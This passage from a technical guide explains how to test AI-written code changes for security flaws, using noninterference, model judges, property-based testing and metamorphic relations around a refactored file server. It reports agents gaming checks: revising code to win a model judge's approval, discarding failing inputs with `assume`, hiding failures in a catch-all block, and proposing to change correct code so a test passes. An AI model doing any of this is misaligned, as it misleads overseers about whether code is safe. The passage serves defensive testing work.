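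Human reviewers can notice a danger that no rule mentions. In *SecProbe*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) had experts examine 100 AI-written repairs that had passed tests containing real attacks, and the experts judged eight incomplete. But people make mistakes too. Barr and colleagues cite a study in which people misclassified half of the incorrect rules that a tool had inferred from running programs. They also cite evidence that people judge results faster and more accurately when the test inputs look like real words. A tester who needs a human verdict should therefore send the reviewer a few short, readable cases.

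### Requirements that only a comparison can test

A single run is enough to show that a program breaks the rule that no request opens a file outside `/srv/files`. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) call the sequence of states in one run a trace. A trace property is a set of permitted traces, and a program satisfies it if every trace the program can produce is in that set. Access control is a trace property because a tester can check each run separately for operations that the user had no right to perform.

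A single run may not show whether a program leaks a secret. Suppose syft's report contains `maple42`. A tester can't tell from this report alone whether `maple42` is the password or an ordinary label. But if the tester changes only the password, runs syft again and gets a different report, the password has affected the output.

Clarkson and Schneider use the term "hyperproperty" for a requirement on a program's whole set of traces. Formally, a hyperproperty H is a set of sets of traces, and a program satisfies H if its set of traces, T, is a member of H. Every trace property can be restated as a hyperproperty, but some hyperproperties can't be restated as trace properties, because whether one run is acceptable may depend on what the program does in another.

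Their main example is noninterference, the requirement that secrets must not affect what the public can observe. In the original version, by Goguen and Meseguer, removing the commands of users with high security clearance must not change what users with low clearance see. Chong and Guo (2024), in *Language-Based Security*, trace the form that testers can use most easily to work by Cohen in 1976. Take a program whose behaviour depends only on a public input *l* and a secret input *h*, and let P(*l*, *h*) be everything that the public can observe when it runs. The program satisfies noninterference if:

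**for all *l*, *h*₁ and *h*₂: P(*l*, *h*₁) = P(*l*, *h*₂)**

A test runs the code twice with the same public input but different secrets, then compares the results. A single difference shows a violation, but however many results match, other secrets remain untried.

The file server can break this requirement without opening a forbidden file. Suppose an agent changes the server to answer "forbidden" if a file outside the directory exists and "not found" if it doesn't. An attacker could then find out which files are on the machine. To detect this, a tester can request `../../home/ana/resignation.txt` twice, with and without the file present. The request is *l*, the presence of the file is *h*, and the two answers should be the same.

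Some requirements need more than two runs. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement k-safety if every violation can be demonstrated with at most k finite runs. They prove that any such requirement is equivalent to a one-run requirement on k copies of the program running side by side. A tester can therefore write a function that runs the program twice and fails if the public outputs differ, and use ordinary testing tools on that function. This doesn't work for every hyperproperty. For example, no finite set of slow responses proves that the average response time over all runs is too long, because enough fast responses could still bring it down.

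Clarkson and Schneider also give an example that matters for refactoring. A program chooses unpredictably whether to output 0, 1 or a secret bit. Both 0 and 1 are possible whatever the secret is, so the program satisfies a rule that the set of possible outputs must not depend on the secret. A new version always outputs the secret bit, which reveals the secret. A comparison that accepts any result the old version might have produced would miss this regression, because the old version could also have output either value.

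Noninterference tests raise false alarms when a program is supposed to reveal something about a secret. A login page must respond differently to right and wrong passwords, so the tester has to state which differences are acceptable. Timestamps and random numbers also make outputs differ, unless the tester fixes the clock and the random seed. A test that compares only the text of two responses can also miss leaks, because a secret may affect how long the program takes or whether it finishes.

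### How far to trust a language model's verdict

Asking a model whether code is safe takes little preparation, and several research teams rely on it. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compares such verdicts with other oracles on the CWEval benchmark, using test inputs whose correct verdict was already known. The paper's own method first checks for a crash, then applies 21 written rules to the record of the run. For example, one rule checks whether the program executed an attacker's command. The method asks a model only about cases that remain unclear.

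| What gave the verdict | Unsafe cases flagged | Safe cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Crash or sanitizer report | 68.3% | 2.2% |
| Crash report and written rules | 97.4% | 2.3% |
| The same, with GPT-5.2 for unclear cases | 99.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.2 reading the record of the run | 99.8% | 23.9% |
| GPT-5.2 reading the source code | 72.0% | 50.4% |
| CodeQL | 33.6% | 18.0% |

GPT-5.2 did much better with the record of a run than with source code, because a record describes a single run, while judging code means working out every way it might run. But GPT-5.2 still flagged almost a quarter of the safe runs, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash missed 29% of the unsafe ones. The written rules were more reliable than either model and cost nothing to apply. These figures assume that the tester already has the right input, so they don't measure how hard it is to find one. The rules cover familiar kinds of attack,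 and a project would have to add its own for matters such as which directories are private.

A model's verdict is even less reliable when an agent revises its code to win the model's approval. Le and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini revise its code for five rounds, guided by one oracle at a time, and measured the results with hidden functional and security tests. When a model judged the source code, the share of programs it considered safe rose by 16 percentage points, but the share that passed the hidden tests did not rise. When a model wrote security tests with their expected results, the score on those tests rose by 11.8 points while the score on the hidden tests fell by 1.7. When the oracle relied on crashes, rules and records of runs, the score on the hidden tests rose by 25.2 points.

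False alarm rates vary greatly between models. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes an experiment by Mahmud in which 12 current models reviewed correct and faulty circuit designs written in Verilog. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they rejected from 2% to 59% of the correct ones. The faults were not specifically about security, but a team should still try a model on code known to be safe before letting the model block changes.

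Models judge code more reliably when they have a known answer to compare against. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a model decided whether a reported flaw matched a known vulnerability, and it agreed with two security researchers on 48 of 50 reports. Deciding whether unfamiliar code is safe is harder. *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) reports accuracy of 77% to 81% on that task, even though the model had descriptions of how such vulnerabilities arise.

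Some of a model judge's errors depend on who wrote the code. The eight models in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) systematically underestimated the correctness of code written by humans. If newer models also underestimate the security of human code, they could rate an agent's rewrite above a safer human original. A tester can reduce this risk by giving the judge records of both versions running, without saying which is which.

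Two ratings from the same model are not independent, because both can contain the same mistake. Luo and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna rate 353 repairs in two separate calls, with the correct repair available for comparison. For 312 repairs, the two ratings were within 20 points of each other on a 100-point scale, but this agreement does not show how accurate they were. The disagreements were more informative, as experts examined the other 41 repairs and judged 29 incomplete. Reviewing such cases is a good use of expert time when it is short.

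A model can also judge code by reading it, in a test that would normally run the code. In *Cross-Cutting Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 read programs and judged whether they satisfied nine metamorphic relations. The researchers checked only 36 of its judgments in a pilot, and they acknowledge that the approach may miss flaws that appear only when a program runs. Testers who can run the code have little reason to rely on a model's reading instead.

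### From a requirement to an oracle

The choice of oracle can follow these steps, shown here for the refactored file server.

1. **State what must never happen.** Here, no caller may make `serve` open a file outside `/srv/files`. If nobody has written such a rule, the tester can look for one in the checks the old code performs, in past vulnerabilities and in the project's documentation, or ask the people who run the system which data is private.
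2. **Decide how many runs can reveal a violation.** One run is enough for this rule, so the tester can check each run separately. A second rule, that callers must not learn which outside files exist, needs two runs.
3. **Make the event visible.** The tester can replace `open` with a version that records each path. The test must then decide for itself whether the path is inside the directory. If it copies the new code's `startswith` check, it will approve the very flaw it should find. The test must also not open the forbidden file itself. Le and colleagues automatically check for mistakes of this kind, and their checks rejected 11.4% of the attack scripts that models had written for one benchmark.
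4. **Try the rule on the old version.** If the old version passes, the tester can use it as a second oracle and investigate every request that it refused and the new version accepts. If it fails, the tester should report the flaw and rely on the rule for those inputs.
5. **Add a crash oracle where it helps.** A sanitizer would add little for this Python function. `PermissionError` is how the server refuses a request, so the test must not count it as a crash.
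6. **Use judgement for what remains.** If there is no clear rule and no trustworthy version to compare with, a model can read the records of runs and pass the doubtful ones to a person.

The request `../files-private/x` gives different results under different oracles:

| Oracle | Result for the new version | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | misses the flaw | the server returns the file normally |
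| Rule about opened files | flags it | the recorded path is outside `/srv/files` |
| Adding `./` must not change the result | misses it | the server accepts both names |
| Presence of an outside file must not change the response | flags it | the server returns the file if it exists and reports an error if it doesn't |
| Old version | flags it | the old server refuses the request |

For this change, the tester should check the new code against both the rule about opened files and the old version. Comparing it with the old version may reveal a lost protection that the rule doesn't cover. The rule will still work after somebody accepts a faulty change and the faulty code becomes the old version in the next comparison.

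## Property-based testing of security rules

In property-based testing, the tester writes a rule, called a property, and a short program, called a generator, that produces inputs to test it. For example, the property might be that no request may open a file outside `/srv/files`, and the generator would produce the requests.

### From QuickCheck to Hypothesis

*QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) introduced property-based testing as a library of about 300 lines for the programming language Haskell. A programmer writes each property as a small function that returns true or false. For example, joining two lists and reversing the result should give the same list as reversing each one and joining them in the opposite order. QuickCheck calls the function on 100 random pairs of lists and reports either that all of them passed or the pair for which the function returned false. In one of the paper's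 examples, the programmer forgets to swap the order, and the first trial fails on the lists `[2]` and `[-2, 1]`. The code for reversing lists was correct and the mistake was in the property, so a failure doesn't always mean that the program has a bug.

Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, put the idea in a general form. Let *X* be the set of possible inputs, *f* the program, *pre* a condition that valid inputs satisfy, and *P* the property. The program is correct if:

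**for all *x* in *X*: if *pre*(*x*), then *P*(*x*, *f*(*x*))**

There are usually too many inputs to try them all, so the test checks a sample. Testers normally keep to valid inputs, because a failure on an invalid one is usually a false alarm. Security tests need invalid inputs too, because attackers can send them. An attacker can send the file server any string, so *X* is the set of all strings and there is no precondition.

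Hypothesis is a widely used library of this kind for Python. It tries 100 inputs unless the tester sets another number. This test applies it to the file server, with the import lines left out:

```python
SEGMENTS = [".", "..", "files", "files-private", "reports", "report.txt"]
names = st.lists(st.sampled_from(SEGMENTS), min_size=2, max_size=2).map("/".join)

@settings(max_examples=200)
@given(names)
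def test_opens_only_files_inside_root(name):
    opened = []

    def fake_open(path, mode):
        opened.append(os.path.realpath(path))
        return io.BytesIO(b"")

    with patch("server.open", fake_open, create=True):
        try:
            server.serve(name)
        except PermissionError:
            pass  # refusing a request is safe

    for path in opened:
        assert os.path.commonpath([ROOT, path]) == ROOT
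```

The generator, `names`, picks two segments from the list and joins them with a slash. While `serve` runs, `fake_open` replaces Python's `open`, recording each path and returning an empty file. The last two lines check the property. The old version passes this test, and the refactored version fails it on `../files-private`.

The test would also pass for a server that refused every request or one that read its files without calling `open`, because `opened` would stay empty in both cases. The tester therefore needs another test that requests `report.txt` and checks that `opened` contains exactly one path.

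Generated inputs that fail a test are often longer than necessary, so Hypothesis shrinks them by trying simpler versions and keeping each one that still fails. If the test fails on `reports/../../files-private/report.txt`, Hypothesis can drop `report.txt` and then `reports/..`, which goes into a directory and straight back out, leaving `../files-private`. Without the `..`, the name leads to a file inside the root and the test passes, so shrinking stops and the developer gets a short name in which every part matters. Shrinking was an early addition to QuickCheck by Andy Gill, a user who had found large counterexamples hard to understand.

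The tester should then keep the shrunk input as a permanent test. In Hypothesis, the line `@example("../files-private")` above the test function makes every later run try that name before any generated ones. Later runs still check the property against generated names, so they can find other mistakes.

Writing a property takes more thought than writing a single example, but it can detect many more faults. *Spec-Driven PBT* (Shukla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 40 Python projects in which researchers planted small faults in the code. Each property-based test detected about 50 times as many of them as the average unit test, which checks chosen examples.

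### The generator decides what a test can find

With a different generator, a test of the same property could run for years without finding the flaw. Suppose the generator builds each name by choosing characters at random from the 95 printable characters on an English keyboard. The shortest names that reveal the flaw begin with `../files` and continue with a character other than a slash. The chance that eight random characters spell `../files` is 1 in 95⁸, or about 1 in 6.6 quadrillion, and longer spellings of the same attack are even less likely. At a million names a second, the average wait would be about 200 years.

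The generator in the test above does far better. It has six choices for each of two segments, so there are 36 possible names, and only `../files-private` reveals the flaw. Each trial finds it with a chance of 1/36. If the trials are independent, the chance that all 200 miss it is:

**(35/36)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.4%**

With the default of 100 trials, the chance of missing the flaw is about 6%. Hypothesis is designed to avoid repeating inputs, so its chance is lower. A simple loop could try all 36 names, but random selection becomes more useful as names get longer, since the same six segments make 9,330 names of up to five segments.

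The tester had to think of `files-private`, but a more general generator can build such names itself by altering the name of the root directory, for example by adding a random character, removing one or capitalizing a letter. Most names with an added character would reveal the flaw, and the other alterations might reveal different mistakes in comparing paths. The generator still never produces an absolute path, a symbolic link or a Windows-style backslash, so a passing test is no evidence about how the code handles these until the tester adds them.

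A tester can also exclude the dangerous inputs by accident. Hypothesis's `assume` function discards inputs that don't meet a condition. A tester who considers `..` invalid in a file name might write `assume(".." not in name)`, and the test would then pass for the refactored server.

*PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries, choosing bugs that ordinary random inputs almost never trigger. AI agents then tried to find the bugs by writing property-based tests from the documentation. In 31% of a sample of failures, the agent had used `assume` to discard the inputs that triggered the bug. In another 31%, the generator's range of values was too narrow to include them. The best model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 83.4% of the bugs, and Shukla, Gupta and colleagues later reached 88% with Claude Opus 5.

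A condition can also let through plenty of inputs, nearly all of them too easy. Claessen and Hughes ran into this when testing a program for unification, which tries to make two expressions identical by filling in their variables. Many of their properties applied only when unification succeeded. It almost always succeeds if one of the expressions is just a variable, and over 95% of the cases that met the condition were of this kind. Every property passed, but the tests had hardly touched the difficult cases. Claessen and Hughes then wrote a generator that makes each pair by replacing different parts of one expression with variables, which cut the share of trivial cases to 20–25%. They recommend checking what the generator produces. For the file server, a tester can count how many names leave the root directory and how many of those end up in a directory with a similar name.

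### What a run without failures shows

Suppose a test runs *n* times without a failure, and let *p* be the chance that a single generated input breaks the property. If the trials are independent, the chance of no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably consistent with this result, set the chance to 5%:

**(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05**

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and so:

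**p ≈ 3/n**

By the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in 200 trials can be 95% confident that no more than about 3/200, or 1.5%, of the inputs this generator produces would break the property. By the same rule, a tester needs about 3/*p* trials to have a 95% chance of finding a flaw that each trial hits with chance *p*. The flaw in the file server has *p* = 1/36, so it requires about 108 trials.

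This bound applies to inputs drawn by the generator, but an attacker chooses inputs deliberately. If the generator builds names from random characters, 200 passing trials support the claim that at most 1.5% of such names are dangerous. That claim is correct, since the true share is about 1 in 6.6 quadrillion, but an attacker who reads the code needs only one dangerous name and can send it every time. Claessen and Hughes note that random testing works best when the test inputs resemble the ones the program will receive in use. For a program under attack, those include inputs chosen because they break it.

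Improving the generator therefore helps more than running more trials. Going from 200 to 20,000 random strings lowers the bound from 1.5% to 0.015%, but the test will still almost certainly miss the flaw. Switching to the six segments makes the flaw likely to appear within the first hundred trials.

### A security bug on the 75th trial

Some property-based testing libraries include dangerous values in their generators, so the tester doesn't have to think of them. For example, the JavaScript library fast-check can generate the name `__proto__`. Most JavaScript objects inherit data and functions from a shared parent, called a prototype, which a program can reach under that name. If a program lets users choose the names under which it stores data, an attacker may be able to change the prototype and so affect unrelated objects. Every new user might then appear to be an administrator. This attack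 is called prototype pollution.

Dubien (2023), in *Detect prototype pollution automatically*, explains that fast-check now generates names such as `__proto__` and `toString` more often. This made prototype pollution easier to trigger, but a test could still miss its effects, so the project added a separate tool that detects changes to the shared prototypes. With both changes, testing found a known vulnerability in lodash, a popular JavaScript library, after nine trials.

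*Property-Based Testing Caught a Security Bug I Never Would Have Found* (Dakwala), from the makers of Amazon's AI coding tool Kiro, gives an example from AI-written code. Kiro was writing part of a chat application that stores users' API keys, which are passwords for online services. It derived a property from the written requirements: a user who saves a key under a provider's name and then loads it should get the same key back. Kiro tested this with fast-check, and on trial 75 of 100 the generator used `__proto__` as the provider's name. JavaScript does not replace an object's prototype with text, so the program returned an empty object instead of the key. Shrinking then reduced the key to a single space, which suggested that the name was causing the problem.

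The property described ordinary behaviour and didn't mention security, but the test found the flaw because the generator included a hostile name. Most programs that store and retrieve data have a property like this, so testers can often find such flaws without writing a special security rule.

This is the vendor's own account of a feature it sells, and one success doesn't show how often the method works. Dakwala also writes that an attacker could not have exploited the flaw in the code as it stood, because the affected object existed only briefly and the program never changed the prototype that other objects share. A later refactor could have made it dangerous. If the chance of generating the name was about 1 in 75 per trial, a run of 100 trials would miss it about a quarter of the time. Dubien recommends many more trials when a test is new, and fewer for the routine runs after that.

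### Sequences of operations

The file server treats each request separately, but many protections depend on what happened earlier. For example, after a user logs out, the program must refuse the user's old session token. A test of this rule has to generate a sequence of operations. Hypothesis' *Stateful testing* describes how the tester lists the possible actions and the library searches for a sequence that ends in a failure.

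```python
class Sessions(RuleBasedStateMachine):
    tokens = Bundle("tokens")

    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__()
        self.app = App()
        self.active = set()

    @rule(target=tokens, user=st.sampled_from(["ana", "ben"]))
    def login(self, user):
        token = self.app.login(user)
        self.active.add(token)
        return token

    @rule(token=tokens)
    def logout(self, token):
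        self.app.logout(token)
        self.active.discard(token)

    @rule(token=tokens)
    def read(self, token):
        assert self.app.can_read(token) == (token in self.active)

TestSessions = Sessions.TestCase
```

Each function marked `@rule` is an action that Hypothesis may take at any point. The bundle `tokens` holds every token that `login` has returned, so later steps can use them even after a logout. The set `active` models the correct behaviour by holding exactly the tokens that should work. The last line of `read` compares the application with this model. It fails if a token works after logout or if the application refuses a token that should still work.

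Suppose an agent makes the application faster by caching the result of each token check, but `logout` doesn't clear the cache. A conventional test logs in, logs out and tries to read. It passes because the application has no cached result for the token. The flaw appears only if the user also reads before logging out. Hypothesis can find a long sequence that includes these steps and shrink it to four: log in, read, log out, read.

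Shukla, Gupta and colleagues found a similar dependence on history in an AI-written photo-sharing application. Under the requirements, following a public account should take effect immediately. Their agent tested this from six starting points, such as after an earlier unfollow or after the other user had lifted a block. It worked in five cases. In the sixth, a user had asked to follow a private account, and its owner had then made it public. A new follow attempt stayed pending because the program found the old request and returned its status without checking whether the account was still private. This error blocked a follow that should have been allowed, but the same mistake would be a security flaw if a public account became private and the program went on using an old approval.

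Bugs that involve several operations are also harder for AI agents to find. In PBT-Bench, the eight models in the original comparison found an average of 66% of the bugs that depended on one condition, 60% of those that needed several conditions at once, and 51% of those that spanned several calls. Jing and colleagues later tested Claude Opus 4.8, which found 88%, 83% and 76%, respectively.

### Properties written by AI models

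Finding good properties has long been the main obstacle to using this method, and AI models can now propose them. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic and elsewhere, built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and ran it on 933 modules from 100 Python packages. The agent reads a module's code and documentation, proposes properties the code appears intended to have, and tests them with Hypothesis. When a test fails, the agent assesses whether the fault is in the program or the test, and reports the failures it classifies as real bugs.

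The agent wrote 984 reports. Maaz and colleagues had a model score them all, then reviewed a random sample of 50 from the top 80%.

| Reports reviewed | Valid bugs | Valid and worth reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 50 sampled from the top 80% | 56% | 32% |
| 21 with the highest score on a later, improved scale | 86% | 81% |

The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 56% runs from 42% to 70%. The sample also left out the reports with the lowest scores, so the share for all 984 may be lower. The reviewers often disagreed before they discussed the reports, which shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell what a program is meant to do. At $5.56 a report, each valid bug cost about $10.

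The agent was looking for bugs in general, so these figures are not a detection rate for vulnerabilities. Its instructions are also less suitable for security work because they tell it to treat a failure as a false alarm if every caller already checks the input. That avoids many pointless reports, but a later change could remove one of those checks or add a caller without one. A tester should drop this instruction for code that handles data from outsiders.

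One rejected report shows how a reasonable property can be wrong. The agent tested a dateutil function that calculates the date of Easter, using the property that Easter always falls on a Sunday. For 2480, one of the function's methods returned 19 April, which the test calculated to be a Friday. The maintainers replied that this was intended. The method returns a date in the older Julian calendar, but the test had calculated the weekday using the modern one. A security property can be wrong in the same way if the model bases it on a wrong assumption about who should have access.

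A test can also pass because its error handling hides failures. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues describe a run in which the agent put a whole test inside a block that catches errors. A failed property raises an error in Python, so the block suppressed it and the test passed. The agent noticed this when it reviewed its work, removed the block and found a bug. The dateutil test printed in the research paper has the same defect because it ignores every exception, including the one that a failed property would raise. In the file server test, the `try` block catches only `PermissionError` and the property is checked after the block, so a violation still makes the test fail.

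Newer models still produce many false alarms. Naziri and colleagues ran the same kind of agent with Claude Opus 5 on ten large programs, including the database PostgreSQL and the remote login program OpenSSH. They examined 30 of the test failures and judged only nine to be real faults. In a larger search, they used a model to filter out false alarms, then read and reproduced each remaining candidate before reporting it. Of the 180 bugs they reported, developers had confirmed 109 and rejected three by the time of publication, and 65 of the confirmed bugs were new. Crashes, unhandled errors and programs that stopped responding made up 24 of the 180, and the rest were wrong results.

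A property that is too weak is harder to notice than one that raises false alarms, because the test passes. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review, found that model-written oracles frequently allow behaviour they should forbid. In *Towards LLM-assisted High-Quality Property Generation for Solidity Smart Contracts* (2026), the best model-written properties detected 26% of the faults planted in blockchain programs, and properties written by people detected 32%. The model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, is old, but the human result shows that people also find it difficult to write strong properties.

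Four properties that a model might propose for the file server look similar but give very different results:

| Proposed property | Old version | New version | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| `serve` returns data or raises `PermissionError` | passes | passes | too weak, since it allows any file |
| `serve` refuses every name that contains `..` | fails | fails | too strict, since `reports/../report.txt` is harmless |
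| every opened path begins with `/srv/files` | passes | passes | repeats the mistake in the new code |
| every opened path lies inside `/srv/files` | passes | fails | correct |

Running each property on both versions exposes the one that is too strict, because it fails on code that the tester believes is safe. To find which of the passing properties are too weak, the tester can remove the path check from a copy of the server and see which properties fail. The first would still pass, which shows that it is too weak. The third would fail on a request for `/etc/passwd`, if the generator produces one, so it would seem sound until somebody tried a neighbouring directory.

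The third property is the kind a model may write after reading the new code. Shukla, Gupta and colleagues studied this risk in 25 AI-written applications. One agent read only the code, while the other wrote its first properties from the requirements before it saw the code. Together they found 169 apparent bugs, but both agents found only 70 of them. The agent that started from the requirements found 56 that the other missed, mostly violations of the rules for using the product. The agent that read only the code found 43 that the other missed, often involving malformed input. A model decided which bugs were real, though people who checked 25 of its decisions agreed with all of them.

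The code revealed some problems that no requirement mentioned. In an events application, the sign-up form checked whether a username was taken before the program converted certain characters to a standard form and stored the name. The check could therefore miss a duplicate, because the stored name could differ from the one checked.

In a chat application, both agents found that two pieces of code applied different rules for who could remove a member. The requirements allowed a member with the right permission to remove someone of equal rank. The removal code followed this rule, but the code that decided whether to show the button did not. The agent that had read only the code proposed changing the removal code to match the faulty button code, which would have made its test pass. The agent that had started from the requirements correctly proposed fixing the button code. Testers who ask a model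 for security properties should therefore show it the requirements, or the old version of the code if there are none, before the changed code. The model can then read the change to look for inputs that might violate those properties.

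## Metamorphic testing with related inputs

The property test for the file server works because the tester can write a rule for which paths are inside `/srv/files`. For many programs, nobody can specify every correct answer this way. A large web application may have thousands of pages, many kinds of user, and no complete list of who may open which pages. But a tester may still know how two answers should compare, and metamorphic testing checks such comparisons. For example, if a guest and an administrator both ask for the list of invoices, the guest should not receive any invoice that the administrator doesn't.

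### How the method works

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) introduced the method in *Metamorphic Testing* as a way to learn more from passing tests, which are usually set aside. They assume that the program still contains a mistake that the passing test missed, and they use the test's input and output to build new tests that might reveal it.

One example is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to check that a route is the shortest. But if every connection works in both directions, the shortest routes from A to B and from B to A must be the same length. The tester runs the program both ways and compares the lengths. If they differ, at least one answer is wrong, although the tester may not know which.

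The original request, from A to B, is the source input. The tester applies a transformation to it, here swapping the two ends, to get the follow-up input. The metamorphic relation is the rule that connects the two outputs. For a program *f*, a transformation *T* and a required relation *R*, a test with one follow-up input checks that:

**for every source input *x* that meets the precondition: *R*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*T*(*x*)))**

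The precondition matters. In a network with one-way connections, the route back may correctly be longer, so the test would raise false alarms.

*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, defines a metamorphic relation as a necessary condition, meaning that every correct program satisfies it. A violation therefore reveals a fault, but a faulty program can satisfy the relation too. For example, if a route planner returns a route that is 10 km too long in both directions, a test that checks whether the two lengths match will still pass.

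A metamorphic relation gives the tester an oracle that works for inputs nobody has examined. Terragni (2026) points out in *From Untestable to Testable* that one relation can check any number of generated tests. A property-based testing library can supply the source inputs, so metamorphic and property-based testing work well together.

### Relations for security

The rule about invoices becomes a general relation for access rights. For users *u* and *v* and a request *q*:

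**if rights(*u*) ⊆ rights(*v*), then data(*u*, *q*) ⊆ data(*v*, *q*)**

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". If *v* may do everything that *u* may do, then *v* must receive every record that *u* receives. The tester sends one request as *v*, repeats it as *u* and compares the records. Comparing only the number of records would be a weaker test, because a guest who receives one forbidden invoice still has fewer records than an administrator with ten.

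It is easy to overlook cases where the precondition fails. An administrator who can delete any account may have no right to read its private messages, so neither the administrator's rights nor the account owner's include all of the other's. The relation also holds for an application that shows everything to everybody, so the tester needs another relation to detect that fault. For example, a page reserved for *v* must produce a different response when *u* requests it.

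Testers can also turn an attack on a single request into a relation. If a search returns five customers, adding `' OR '1'='1` to the search text must not return more than five. If it does, the database has treated the added text as part of the query. Noninterference is also a metamorphic relation. The tester changes only a secret, and the public output must stay the same.

*Metamorphic Testing for Cybersecurity* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2016) made an early case for using the method in security, citing new bugs it had found in compilers and in code obfuscators, which make programs hard to read. Other early work looked for a single flaw, such as Heartbleed, in which a server did not check a message's stated length against its actual length. A relation for Heartbleed could require that increasing the stated length, without sending more data, does not make the server return more data.

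### Two relations for the file server

The refactored file server shows how much the choice of relation matters. One relation is that adding `./` to the start of a relative name must not change whether the server accepts it. The other is that if somebody renames `/srv/private`, which is outside the served directory, the server must still refuse requests for the files in it, whatever the new name is.

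```python
def accepts(name):
    fake_open = lambda path, mode: io.BytesIO(b"")
    with patch("server.open", fake_open, create=True):
        try:
            server.serve(name)
            return True
        except PermissionError:
            return False

@given(names)
def test_respelling(name):
    assert accepts("./" + name) == accepts(name)

outside = st.sampled_from(["private", "archive", "files-private", "files2"])

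@given(outside, outside)
def test_renaming(before, after):
    assert accepts(f"../{after}/x") == accepts(f"../{before}/x")
```

The generator `names` comes from the property test. Because the test replaces `open`, the tester can use the new name in the request without renaming anything on disk.

| Relation | Source request | Follow-up request | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respelling | `../files-private/x` | `./../files-private/x` | refuses both | accepts both |
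| Renaming | `../private/x` | `../archive/x` | refuses both | refuses both |
| Renaming | `../private/x` | `../files-private/x` | refuses both | refuses the source, accepts the follow-up |

Only the last row contains a violation. The respelling relation can't reveal this flaw with any input, because `realpath` removes the `./` before the server checks the path. The check therefore receives the same text and gives the same answer both times, whether or not that answer is right. The relation tests how the server resolves names, which the agent didn't change. The relation would catch a check that refuses only names beginning with `..`, because that check would refuse `../private/x` and accept `./../private/x`.

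The renaming relation works because the name of an outside directory should not affect a correct check, but it can affect the faulty new one, which compares the characters of the path. The new name must also resemble `files`, so renaming `private` to `archive` would not reveal the fault.

Chen, Cheung and Yiu similarly chose their follow-up inputs by starting from a suspected error. In one example, a program searches the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 by repeatedly halving it, but a mistake makes it skip an element after some of the splits. It finds 25 correctly. They search next for the neighbours, 18 and 40, because a splitting error is likely to affect nearby elements, and the program finds neither. For a code change, a tester can list everything the new check looks at and ask which items should make no difference to its result.

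Both file server relations would pass if the agent had deleted the check, because the server would then accept every request. The tester should add a relation that requires the server's decision to change from accept to refuse when a file moves from the served directory to `/srv/private`.

Relations can also raise false alarms. The old server correctly refuses `/etc/passwd` and correctly accepts `.//etc/passwd`. Adding `./` turns the absolute path into a relative one that resolves to `/srv/files/etc/passwd`, inside the served directory. The respelling relation therefore holds only for relative names, which are the only ones `names` produces.

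### MST-wi: a catalogue of relations for web applications

Writing relations for every project takes time, but many web applications need the same ones. *Metamorphic Testing for Web System Security* (Bayati Chaleshtari, Pastore and colleagues, 2022) collects 76 of them in a tool, MST-wi. A crawler logs in as several users in turn, follows links, fills in forms and records its actions. MST-wi uses these recordings as source inputs, alters them as an attacker might, and compares the responses.

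Testers write relations in a small language called SMRL, which MST-wi translates into Java. It has operators for logic and for creating follow-up inputs, along with functions for common questions about websites, such as whether a user could reach an address by clicking. In plain English, one of its access control relations reads:

```text
For each action in a session recorded as user A:
  IF   user B does not supervise user A
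  AND  user B cannot reach the action's address by clicking
  AND  MST-wi can create a copy of the session with B's login
  THEN A's response was an error page
  OR   B's response differs from A's
```

This relation assumes that the site shows each user links only to the pages that user may open, so it needs no list of permissions. In Jenkins, a server that builds and tests software, one user's pages had no link to the address that starts a build machine. When that user requested the address directly, Jenkins gave the same response it gave an authorised user, which violated the relation.

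Other relations in the catalogue change the sequence of actions, the connection or the data:

| Change to the recorded session | What must happen |
|---|---|
| Send the login over an unencrypted connection | the response differs from that of a normal login |
| Leave out the step that confirms an email address | the later login fails or gives a different response |
| Let a year pass after the login | the next page differs, because the site should ask for a new password |
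| Sign up again while logged in | the site issues a new session identifier |
| Replace a value in the address with a file path | the site returns an error or content this user could already see |

Bayati Chaleshtari and colleagues checked how many of 223 CWE weaknesses that result from breaking security design principles could be tested this way. They could write relations for 101 of them, or 45%. The 45% is the share of weaknesses a relation could test for, not a detection rate. The share was 79% for input validation and 57% for authorisation, but only 21% for encryption. About half of the 122 weaknesses they couldn't cover require analysing the program itself. Others need a person to interpret the output, or concern systems without a web interface.

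In tests on Jenkins and the website management system Joomla, MST-wi found 12 of 14 vulnerabilities, reported as 85%. The table shows where the 14 came from.

| Vulnerabilities | Jenkins | Joomla | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known flaws that an attacker could trigger through the web interface | 20 | 16 | 36 |
| Of these, flaws that the catalogue addresses | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Of these, flaws the researchers could reproduce | 8 | 2 | 10 |
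| New flaws that MST-wi itself had found | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Total in the evaluation | 11 | 3 | 14 |
| Detected | 9 | 3 | 12 |

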